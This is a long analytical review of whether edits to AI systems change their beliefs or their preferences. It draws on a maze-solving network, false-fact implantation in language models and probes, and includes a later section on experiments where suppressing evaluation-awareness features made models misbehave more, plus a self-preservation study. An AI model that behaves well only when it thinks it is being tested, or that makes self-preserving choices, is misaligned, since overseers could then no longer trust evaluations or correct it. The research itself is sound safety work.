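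The analysis assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it has true beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and that it maximises its expected utility, which the observer can measure. Grounding is weaker than having a true model of the world, because two models can give the same predictions for the training environment but different ones for other environments. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

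In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. Two in five patients naturally have good blood pressure. Among them, half recover with treatment 0 and all recover with treatment 1. The system then moves to patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

Nobody has observed how the treatments work for the other three fifths once the drug has changed their blood pressure. These patients may differ in other ways from those who had good blood pressure without the drug, so the results for one group may not predict the results for the other.

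| | Known recoveries | If none of the others recover | If all of the others recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |

The system may believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 (40 against 80) to 80 points better (100 against 20). Bellot and colleagues write these limits as an advantage of −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. They give two complete models that agree on every training observation but differ on which treatment is better. In the first, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent; in the second, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. The system could have learned either model, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

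Their first theorem shows that, in general, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision is better even in the least favourable comparison. In the simplest case, that comparison assumes that every unobserved outcome is as bad as possible for the better decision and as good as possible for the worse one. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had naturally had good blood pressure.

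Observing the agent in several environments helps as long as its beliefs are accurate in each of them. The observer also has to know what the agent thinks has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure is different, the observer can't use the agent's earlier behaviour to rule out any decision.

Weaker assumptions give wider limits. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the limits widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers, the limits become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's utility relates to the measured one, past behaviour places no limit on the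 agent's preferences between the treatments.

An edit is likely to violate one of these assumptions, since a belief edit can make the agent's beliefs false even in training and a preference edit changes its utility. The observer also has to know what each of the two readings predicts before using a test to choose between them. In the medical example, even the unedited system might choose either treatment. If it chose treatment 0 after an edit, this wouldn't show that the edit had changed its choice, let alone whether it had done so by changing its beliefs or its preferences. Testing the unedited system first would reveal its original choice, but not the reason for it.

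### Does the test measure the edit or the extrapolation?

A trained network gives an output even for pictures unlike any it trained on. Training rewarded the maze network for what it did in its training mazes and did not directly constrain what it would do with a giant piece of cheese. If the edited mouse goes left 38 per cent of the time when it sees one, the edit may have changed its preferences. Alternatively, the edit may have changed its belief, and the network may happen to turn right in response to an enormous yellow shape. The result would then show how the network extrapolates rather than what the edit changed.

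This objection applies especially to reactive policies. Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues, and Rolland and colleagues all assume that the agent adopts the best policy for each new environment. People do this to some extent. As Cao and colleagues note, the economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when governments change the conditions they face. The maze network follows one fixed rule and has no memory, so it can't learn from its first few moves that the maze now works differently. If the experimenter secretly swapped left and right, the network would keep making the same choices from the same pictures.

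Further training in the new maze would give the network a new policy, but it could also overwrite the edit. The trainer would also have to supply a reward, and the new behaviour might reflect that reward rather than the edited network's earlier preferences.

Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and makes the room colder. It is following the same rule as before, and the new wiring has changed only the result. An observer could say that the thermostat now wants a cold room, or that it wants a warm one and falsely believes it is controlling a heater, but both descriptions add something that isn't there. The same might be true of such descriptions of an edited network in an unfamiliar maze.

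The best reply is that extrapolation can easily explain a single odd response, but not a long run of successful predictions. Suppose the belief reading predicts that the mouse will go left more often when the cheese is larger, less often when it can see that the left path is empty, and no more often than before the edit when it can see the cheese on the right. If the edited mouse does all this, and responds as predicted to a dozen other changes, random extrapolation could explain the results only by a strange coincidence. Someone tossing a coin to guess the direction of ten unrelated changes would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts.

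This reply is convincing only if the tests differ enough from each other. A network drawn to yellow areas would respond as predicted to ten sizes of cheese, but those ten results would support the belief reading hardly any better than one would. The experimenter should also write down the predictions before running the tests, because it is easy to find a belief or preference that fits a handful of results afterwards.

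If the network was trained on mazes with large cheese and on mazes with valuable corners, but never on both together, it has learned to respond to each feature. It may still mishandle a maze with both, but its behaviour there is better evidence than its behaviour in a maze with a kind of cheese it has never seen, because the test involves less extrapolation.

The predictions may also succeed for some changes to the environment and fail for others. The mouse might respond to larger cheese as if it had a new belief, yet keep going left when it can see that the path is empty. Neither a simple belief edit nor a simple preference edit would then explain its behaviour. Calling the change a belief edit could still help to predict how the mouse responds to larger cheese, but an engineer who relied on that label would wrongly expect the mouse to stop going left once it saw the empty path.

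## What the network's internals and the agent's reports can add

Two networks can have exactly the same policy but compute it by different steps. Looking inside them can therefore reveal differences that their behaviour wouldn't, even if we observed it in every possible situation. This offers some hope of finding out whether an edit changed beliefs or preferences.

### Two programs for one mouse

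Suppose a mouse at a fork sees cheese on the left, cheese on the right or no cheese. The right path also leads to a corner, which the mouse likes half as much as cheese. One program for this mouse finds the cheese, works out what each path is worth, and takes the better one:

```
place  = find_cheese(picture)
cheese = 1
corner = 0.5
left   = cheese if place is "left", otherwise 0
right  = corner + (cheese if place is "right", otherwise 0)
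take the path with the higher total
```

Another program is only a lookup table:

| Picture | Move |
|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | left |
| Cheese on the right | right |
| No cheese | right |

Both programs make the same move for every picture. Suppose an engineer wants the mouse to always go left. In the first program, the engineer can fix `place` at "left" or add 2 to the total for the left path. In the table, the engineer can write "left" in the last two rows. All three edits produce the same policy, but anyone who reads the first program can see whether its stored location or its values changed. The table stores neither, so editing it is not clearly a change in beliefs or in preferences.

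A second edit can reveal the difference even to someone who can't read the program. If the engineer raises the value of the corner to 1.2, the mouse with the fixed location always goes right, because 1.2 is more than 1. The mouse with the bonus for the left path goes right only when the cheese is there. The two mice had the same policy before this edit, so no one could have predicted this difference from the policy alone.

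A trained network has no variable called `place`, so researchers have to find the activations that serve the same function, and they need some idea of what that function is.

### What a belief or a preference does

We can define beliefs and preferences by what they do. On this view, part of a network is a belief about where the cheese is if observations set it, new observations correct it, and many computations use it whatever the agent's goal. A mouse needs to know where the cheese is whether it wants to eat it, guard it or get away from the smell.

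A preference for cheese should stay the same when the mouse learns where the cheese is. It should also combine with the mouse's beliefs, so that the mouse goes wherever it expects the cheese to be. If an experimenter removes the preference, the mouse should still be able to use the cheese's location for other purposes.

| What the experimenter does | Belief about where the cheese is | Taste for cheese |
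|---|---|---|
| Moves the cheese in plain view | changes | stays the same |
| Shows that an earlier report was false | changes | stays the same |
| Gives the mouse a reason to avoid cheese | stays the same and still guides it | changes or is outweighed |

Channel 55 in the maze network tracks the cheese's location, as a belief about that location should. But the last test requires a second goal, and the network has only one.

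Some ordinary mental states don't fit these definitions. Hunger is a desire, but eating a meal reduces it, and some people hold beliefs that no evidence will change. An action value that a mouse has learned from experience is also hard to classify. Experience sets and corrects it, as it does a belief, but the value would also change if the mouse lost its taste for cheese.

Even if every part of a network fitted one definition or the other, we would still be assuming that whatever does these jobs should be called a "belief" or a "preference". No measurement of the network could establish that, so it is the kind of assumption that the impossibility result requires, much like a normative assumption. For example, even someone who can read the mouse's program has to assume that the mouse isn't acting against its own wishes in order to rule out double negation.

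But this assumption seems much safer than assuming that the mouse likes cheese. It applies to every agent in the same way and doesn't specify what any of them wants. Engineers can also check some of its consequences, such as whether good evidence undoes an edit, without deciding what "belief" means.

### Does a model believe what someone has implanted?

Language models are easier to test in this way than the mouse, because one fact can be relevant to many of their tasks and experimenters can argue with them. A model that repeats a false claim may believe it, or may only be going along with whoever supplied it. In the second case, the experimenter has changed what the model is inclined to say but not its beliefs.

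Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs of belief when they implanted facts in language models. The model should use the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, keep to it under challenge, and represent it internally as it represents things it already knows. They chose 24 false facts, from the plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They implanted the facts one at a time in the model Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

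- Prompting: they stated the fact in the model's standing instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts.
- Mechanistic editing: they altered weights so that a subject led to a different object, such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" leading to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

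To test whether the model used the fact about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having another model argue with it for four turns.

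| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | usually | often gives it up |
| Mechanistic editing | rarely | rarely |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually, except for absurd facts |

Prompted models used the false fact even in calculations several steps removed from it, but often dropped it when challenged. Using a fact widely is weak evidence of believing it, because someone playing a part can also work out what their character would say. The models trained on documents were much more likely to keep the false fact when challenged, and often argued back. Letting one of them think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), made almost no difference.

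Resistance to argument can be a sign of belief even if evidence is supposed to correct beliefs, because people who know the right temperature for a cake don't change their minds whenever someone contradicts them. The test is whether the implanted fact gives way to the same evidence that would overturn an ordinary one. Some of the implanted facts also appeared in one task but not in another. The model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text. This doesn't fit the model having a single belief about gravity that it uses in every task.

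### Looking for truth inside the model

Slocum and colleagues examined the internal representations with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. They trained one kind of probe to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. Whether the facts had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents, these probes usually classified the false fact as true and the correct one as false, except when the false fact was absurd.

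So the probe gave similar results for the prompted models and the trained ones, even though the prompted models were far quicker to abandon the fact. It may have detected what the model was treating as true for the conversation. What a model believes about ordinary facts and what it will assert about them usually coincide, so a probe trained on such facts can be accurate without distinguishing the two.

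They then tried a stricter test on the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes to distinguish the false facts from the implanted true ones and 20 other true facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones implanted through documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

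A probe can find the false facts even if the model believes them. The generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to be partly detecting whether a statement was normal or unexpected. A person might likewise remember learning something from a sensational newspaper and still believe it. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that differences left by the training process could remain.

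In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact at the start of each document. They then gave it new facts and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts.

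Next, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever mentioning the tag in its answer or written reasoning. The model then mentioned the tag less often, but they point out that the reward could have taught it to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believed the fact. This made their main measure of belief less trustworthy.

They therefore also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make more likely. They measured how much words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt brought up these words far more than an empty prompt did. In the trained models, it brought them up about as little as a true fact did.

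This counts against the idea that the model was thinking "this is false" while pretending otherwise. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the fact, since an actor absorbed in a part may not be thinking that the lines are false either. The trained model also gave up the facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, and they don't claim that it believes what the prompt tells it about its own situation.

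### Asking for a probability and checking it against the action

Economists sometimes ask people what they expect, and researchers can do the same with a language model, but its answer may have little to do with its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a stated probability could be the one a model acts on.

As in their other experiments on medical diagnosis, they ask a model separately for a probability and for a decision, giving it the same details about the patient each time. They know whether the patient really has the condition, and the model doesn't. If $p$ is the model's true belief, $a$ its action and $\theta$ the patient's actual state, then

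$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

This means that once we know $p$, we learn nothing more about $\theta$ from $a$. For example, suppose the model diagnoses illness in half of the patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of being ill. If the stated chance contains all the information the model has about their illness, the patients it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest.

| Patients given a 30% chance | Ill, if the model acts on that figure | Ill, if it knows more than it states |
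|---|---|---|
| The half it diagnoses as ill | 30% | 50% |
| The other half | 30% | 10% |

In the last column, the model must be using information that its stated probability leaves out. This reasoning doesn't require the stated probability to be accurate. If 60 per cent of these patients were really ill, the figure should be 60 per cent in both halves, whatever probability the model stated. The reasoning also works for an agent that chooses by softmax, because the patient's details affect its choice only through its belief, and the remaining randomness is unrelated to the patient.

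The observer needn't know how much the model dislikes a missed illness or a false alarm, but must assume that the utility of a diagnosis can depend on whether the patient is ill and not on the details the model sees. Otherwise, a model could like diagnosing patients over 50, and such preferences could explain any pattern of decisions without any beliefs. Yamin and colleagues accept that nothing observable separates a preference that tracks illness through the patient's details from a belief about illness, and they choose to count such a preference as a belief. The choice is reasonable, but it settles by definition some of the cases in which we would most like to know whether an edit changed a belief or a preference.

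A second condition is that as the model's stated probability of illness rises, it shifts towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that has the stated beliefs. This doesn't prove that the model itself holds those beliefs. An agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies the first condition, and a clever enough liar could satisfy both.

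They tested four models (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, so the actions contained information about the patients that the stated probabilities did not.

The failures were often small. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a patient's condition if they knew the model's action as well as its stated probability. Knowing the action reduced the error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for the others, though for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek the average improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only Llama clearly violated the second condition, and only on fever. Llama's stated probabilities also changed more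 than the others' when the prompt explained how they would be scored.

If an edit changes a model's stated probabilities and its decisions together, and the decisions still add no information about the patients beyond those probabilities, the test gives some support to the view that the edit changed the model's beliefs. But the test would miss some belief edits. Suppose a model weighs both kinds of error equally and diagnoses illness when it thinks illness is more likely than not. An edit then makes it act as if the odds of illness were four times as high, without changing the probabilities it states. It now diagnoses anyone whose stated probability of illness is above 20 per cent, because it treats odds of 1 to 4 as even. A model that has come to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm would do the same. In both cases, the stated probability still determines the decision,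 so the decision adds no information about the patient.

Reports can also be wrong for other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model often said that it could not introspect reliably.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

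A language model may behave better when it recognises a situation as a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that investigated this in an earlier model. Researchers found *features*, recognisable patterns in the model's activations, that seemed to represent a situation as artificial or suspicious. Some had become more active on artificial tests during training. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested less often and generally misbehaved more, though no more than two earlier Claude models did.

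If the edit changed the model's beliefs, the model no longer thought it was being tested, and its behaviour showed what it would do in real use. Its preferences would be unchanged, and the edit would have revealed that it cared about being watched. Alternatively, the edit may have weakened the model's disposition to behave well. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism, and suggests that awareness of being tested might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, the model's earlier good behaviour needn't have been an attempt to impress anyone.

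The change in behaviour doesn't show which of these readings is right. A feature for suspicious content might also help the model recognise dishonest requests in ordinary use, in which case suppressing it would make the model less wary of everyone. In one conversation, the edited model stated that it was breaking a rule and broke it anyway. That suggests the edit hadn't simply made it forget the rule, but the model could either have come to believe that nobody was testing it or have become less inclined to obey. The features predicted the unedited model's misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they can't explain most of the variation in its behaviour.

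The same ambiguity arose with a later model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic thought the model might behave worse in real use than in tests. But it also thought that considering whether a request was a test might be part of how the model recognised attempted misuse, in which case the model would consider this in real use too. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be very hard to test.

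Results from other models are mixed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Claude Opus 4.5, in which suppression reduced talk of being tested but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that this model had been trained differently and relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to do the right thing. A commenter on his post warns that suppressing such talk may affect several things at once, such as the model's readiness to say controversial things and its awareness of what influences its decisions.

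*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct problem for the belief reading. It tested two edits to the model Qwen3-30B-Thinking, one suppressing the representation of being tested and one amplifying it. The model made self-preserving choices 33.2 per cent of the time without an edit, 22.4 per cent with one edit and 27.0 per cent with the other. If the model had been hiding a wish to preserve itself whenever it thought it was being tested, suppressing that thought should have raised the rate. The results varied a lot, so they may be mostly noise, but they are also what we would expect if both edits disrupted the model in some general way.

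Researchers also cannot rely on the model's reports about tests, because a model whose output no longer mentions tests may still recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that three quantities are related but do not always vary together: how strongly a model represents being tested, how often its output mentions this, and how much the representation affects its behaviour.

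It would help to study a model in which researchers know how the belief affects behaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes such a model. Researchers trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, when it was being tested but not in real use, and taught it that a certain cue always meant a test. Adding a vector to its activations made it act as if it were in real use even during a test. The vector is unlikely to have worked by reminding the model of ethical principles, because leaving out type hints isn't wrong.

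The vector might still have reduced the model's inclination to write type hints without changing whether it believed it was being tested. Researchers could check by training the model to do several unrelated things when it is being tested, such as ending its answers with a date or writing temperatures in Celsius. If a vector derived without using any of these habits stopped all of them, but the model still did the same things when it had other reasons to, a change in one shared belief would explain this much better than a separate change in each inclination.

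## Whether a reactive policy has separate beliefs and preferences

Suppose we can't tell from any test whether the edited mouse believes something new or wants something new. Some philosophers would say that one of these descriptions may still be false. Others would say that there is no further fact to find out.

### Beliefs as whatever makes sense of behaviour

Philosophers in the second group are *interpretivists*. One of them, Daniel Dennett, describes in *True believers* (1981) a method everyone uses to predict other people. We treat a person as rational, work out what they ought to believe given what they have seen and what they ought to want given their needs, and expect them to act accordingly. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. He claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer",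 whatever it has inside.

In *True believers*, Dennett also argues that the method picks out real patterns, though his account can sound as if beliefs are only a useful fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his later sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires don't exist, though we can't do without talking about them. *True believers* illustrates the real patterns with an example in which a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to buy wine. An Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who can calculate the path of every particle predicts the same thing, but finds the Earthling's success miraculous, because the Martian has never thought of people as having beliefs and can't see how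 anyone could skip the calculation.

Donald Davidson found the same difficulty in language. If a stranger looks at a clear sky and utters an unfamiliar sentence, she may be saying truly that it is sunny or falsely that it is raining. An interpreter has to work out her meaning and her beliefs together. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he compares this problem with decision theory, where a choice also depends on two unknowns, the agent's beliefs and its desires.

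In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis's main rules are that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and that they should be roughly the ones we would have in his place. The physical facts go far beyond Karl's behaviour and include his history, the state of every particle in his body, and what would have happened if things had been different.

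These rules may still leave two interpretations tied. Some philosophers conclude that there is no uniquely correct way to determine what a person means and believes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes.

### The same behaviour in training or everywhere

An interpretivist can still accept that the two edits at the fork were different. The edited mice behaved the same way with the usual cheese but would have responded differently to a larger piece. On this view, what a mouse would do counts even if nobody ever gives it the larger piece, so there can be a fact about which edit took place that behaviour on the training distribution doesn't show.

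Bellot and colleagues attribute beliefs to AI systems in this spirit. Their example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. When they say that an AI system has a model of the world, they make no claim about how it works. But it still matters which model they attribute to it, as their medical example showed.

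Double negation, by contrast, changes no move in any possible maze. An interpretivist would say that "likes cheese and plans well" and "hates cheese and always does what it hates" describe the same mouse, and that the first description is better because it makes more sense of what the mouse does.

For a reactive policy, "all possible behaviour" means precisely the policy's action probabilities for every possible picture. But most of those pictures are random coloured dots, and the network's responses to them may not make sense under any interpretation. An interpretivist therefore has to decide which pictures matter, and which of two interpretations fits better might depend on that choice.

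Simple systems also leave more interpretations open. Dennett considers a thermostat that "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. The same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the device makes its belief a belief about temperature. A system with more senses and more ways to act is harder to reconnect like this without rebuilding it. The maze network is much more complicated than a thermostat, but it has one kind of input and five possible moves.

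### Can a description predict perfectly and still be false?

*Realists* about beliefs and preferences think these are distinct internal states that cause behaviour. If so, a description can match all of the behaviour and still be wrong about its causes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we could represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work, but that wouldn't make the machine a human teller.

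Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out maximising expected utility. A blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. Holmes is now confident that one plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. A theorem like Savage's, which uses only his preferences, would assign him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

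An interpretivist may reply that the story is impossible, because if Holmes would protect Adler in every situation, nothing seems to make it true that he wants to harm her. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it adds an assumption about how beliefs and desires relate to choices, which the theorem doesn't supply. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct are the agent's actual degrees of belief.

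Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against the missing assumption as an empirical claim, because people's choices often don't maximise expected utility. Some people drive three miles further for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If we explain these choices by saying that people take great pleasure in a bargain, and count every other habit and impulse as part of their utility too, then utility becomes whatever is left of their choices after we subtract their beliefs, and it is trivial that they maximise it. The reward that equals the logarithm of the policy explains every edit to the mouse in the same trivial way.

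We could instead treat the assumption as a definition, so that "belief" means the probability the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg object that we would then need a reason to think beliefs in this new sense have anything to do with the beliefs we were asking about. An engineer using this definition could truthfully report that an edit had changed a network's "beliefs" without learning anything about how the network works.

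### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms without its degrees of belief being probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that its preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

For example, we can replace every probability $p$ with

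$$b=9p+1$$

so that impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. The woman who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 now has a degree of belief of 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in no rain. These add up to 11, although she is certain that one or the other will happen. If her rule for choosing subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before weighting the utilities, she takes her umbrella exactly as often as before.

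The two scales seem to describe one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. Meacham and Weisberg report that Zynda goes further and treats as real only what all representations of the agent's preferences share. On this view, it can be true that the woman thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. You would need hardly any time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. In both cases you may think one claim is likelier than the other, but how much likelier you think it is helps to explain the difference in time. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that realists have to say when two representations are different psychological models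 and when they are only different notations. Otherwise it isn't clear what realists are claiming when they call someone's degree of belief 0.6.

The maze network provides less evidence of this kind than a person does. It performs the same number of calculations for every picture, so the time it takes to choose doesn't indicate its confidence, and it can't report any beliefs it has. A realist therefore has to examine its internals. Neither the 5.5 in channel 55 nor 6.4 is a probability, but the 5.5 could still be part of a belief, depending on how the later layers use it.

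Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical ideas taken from everyday talk. Further research may or may not support these ideas, so a particular network may have neither degrees of belief nor utilities.

### Writing a preference as a probability

Some theories treat beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing. According to *predictive processing*, an approach from neuroscience, a brain predicts what it will observe and tries to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its goals. Levine gives the example of a creature that "predicts" a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

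The mathematics behind this starts by turning a utility function into a probability distribution. Suppose there are finitely many possible observations $x$, and none has infinite utility. Define the *goal distribution* $g$ as

$$g(x)=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{u(x')}}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log g(x)=u(x)-\log\sum_{x'}e^{u(x')}$$

The last term is the same for every observation, so it doesn't affect any choice. An agent that maximises its expected utility therefore also maximises the expected value of $\log g$. Since the *surprise* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, the agent also minimises its expected surprise relative to its goals.

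Suppose there are two outcomes, cheese and no cheese, worth 1 and 0 to the mouse. Then $g$ is $e/(e+1)=0.73$ for cheese and 0.27 for no cheese. The logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31, which still differ by 1. Now suppose the cheese is on one side of a fork, there is no corner to attract the mouse, and the mouse thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the cheese is on the left. The expected value of $\log g$ for going left is 0.1 × (−0.31) + 0.9 × (−1.31) = −1.21.

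| | Believed chance that the cheese is on the left | Goal probability of cheese | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.1 | 0.73 | −1.21 | −0.41 |
| After a belief edit | 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.41 | −1.21 |
| After a preference edit | 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.41 | −1.21 |

The two edited mice have identical scores, so they behave identically until someone puts the cheese in plain view on the left. Both mice then believe with probability 1 that the cheese is on the left, but their goal probabilities stay the same, so the belief-edited mouse goes left and the preference-edited mouse goes right. Writing preferences as probabilities therefore changes the notation but keeps the distinction between beliefs and preferences, because observations correct only the believed probabilities.

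Predictive processing needs separate distributions for predictions and goals. If one distribution served as both, an agent could avoid surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there, and a mouse that expected no cheese would be content without any. Levine says the standard answers to this objection are to keep the goal distribution separate and to give the agent a reason to seek information.

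That second answer does change behaviour. In the version Levine describes, an agent minimises its expected surprise minus the information it expects to gain about the hidden state of the world. Suppose the mouse can either have cheese for certain or enter a passage with a 73 per cent chance of cheese. Certain cheese gives an expected surprise of 0.31 and no information, so its total is 0.31. The passage gives an expected surprise of 0.58 but also 0.58 units of information, so its total is zero and the mouse enters it. A mouse that maximised expected utility would take the certain cheese. Both mice have the same $g$, so the difference comes from the added value of information.

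*On Goal-Models*, a forum post inspired by predictive processing, proposes replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which represent how an agent wants the world to be in the same way that a world-model represents how it thinks the world is. The post says the idea is not yet fully formed, but argues that an architect may have a detailed picture of the ideal cathedral without being able to score every inferior one, or to say which gamble between two cathedrals she would accept. It adds that if beliefs and goals are the same type of thing, we can talk about the distance between them and about moving towards a goal.

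The post describes goals as primarily "predicting" actions. If having a goal meant only predicting actions, a reactive policy would be its own goal-model, because it already assigns a probability to every action. Every edit to the mouse would then change its goals by definition. To avoid this, the goal-model has to describe something other than the policy's own moves, such as where the mouse ends up.

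A comment on the post describes a system in which a prediction serves as a goal. A *decision transformer* learns to predict what happens in recorded games. If we give it the statement "the player eventually wins" and have it predict the next move, it plays reasonably well without a utility function. The statement has the form of a belief about the future, but the system keeps using it however badly the game is going, as it would a goal. If an engineer changed the statement to "the player eventually loses", "preference edit" would be the more useful label, even though the engineer had changed only a prediction.

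### A feature that both tracks the cheese and draws the mouse

Channel 55 both tracks where the cheese is and steers the mouse towards it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the channel does nothing else, and that an experimenter has used it to send the mouse to an empty square.

The principle of charity doesn't clearly favour either reading. Either the mouse unreasonably believes that there is cheese on a square the picture shows to be empty, or it has a strange desire to stand on an empty square for no apparent reason. If neither reading makes better sense of the mouse's moves across all the relevant pictures, an interpretivist would conclude that there is no fact about whether the edit changed the mouse's beliefs or its preferences. Turner's use of "motivation" to cover both would then be about as precise as the facts allow.

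In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being. An interpreter can therefore also consider any usual role that the same internal state has in others like him. We could likewise ask what usually causes a high value in channel 55 in unedited copies of the network, and what that value usually does. Cheese usually causes it, so the edited mouse may count as having a false belief. But the high value also usually makes the mouse approach, so its usual role is partly that of a desire.

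For a realist, the answer depends on the rest of the network. If something in the later layers sets how much cheese matters, and an engineer can change it without affecting where the network registers the cheese, then the belief reading is probably true and the preference reading false. If no edit can separate registering the cheese from being attracted to it, the realist should say that the network has no separate belief and preference here, and that both readings are wrong.

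The network's lack of memory doesn't settle whether it has separate beliefs and preferences. Neither the short program nor the lookup table had any memory, but the program represented the cheese's location separately from its value.

A reactive network's beliefs and preferences do not divide cleanly into its activations and its weights. Activations resemble beliefs about the current state, which should follow the evidence, because the network computes them afresh from each picture. Weights resemble a lasting preference, such as a taste for cheese, because they stay fixed. But the weights must also contain whatever the network has learned about walls blocking its way, so changing them could change what it believes about mazes. And an activation close to the output may represent how good it is to go left, which combines a belief with a preference.

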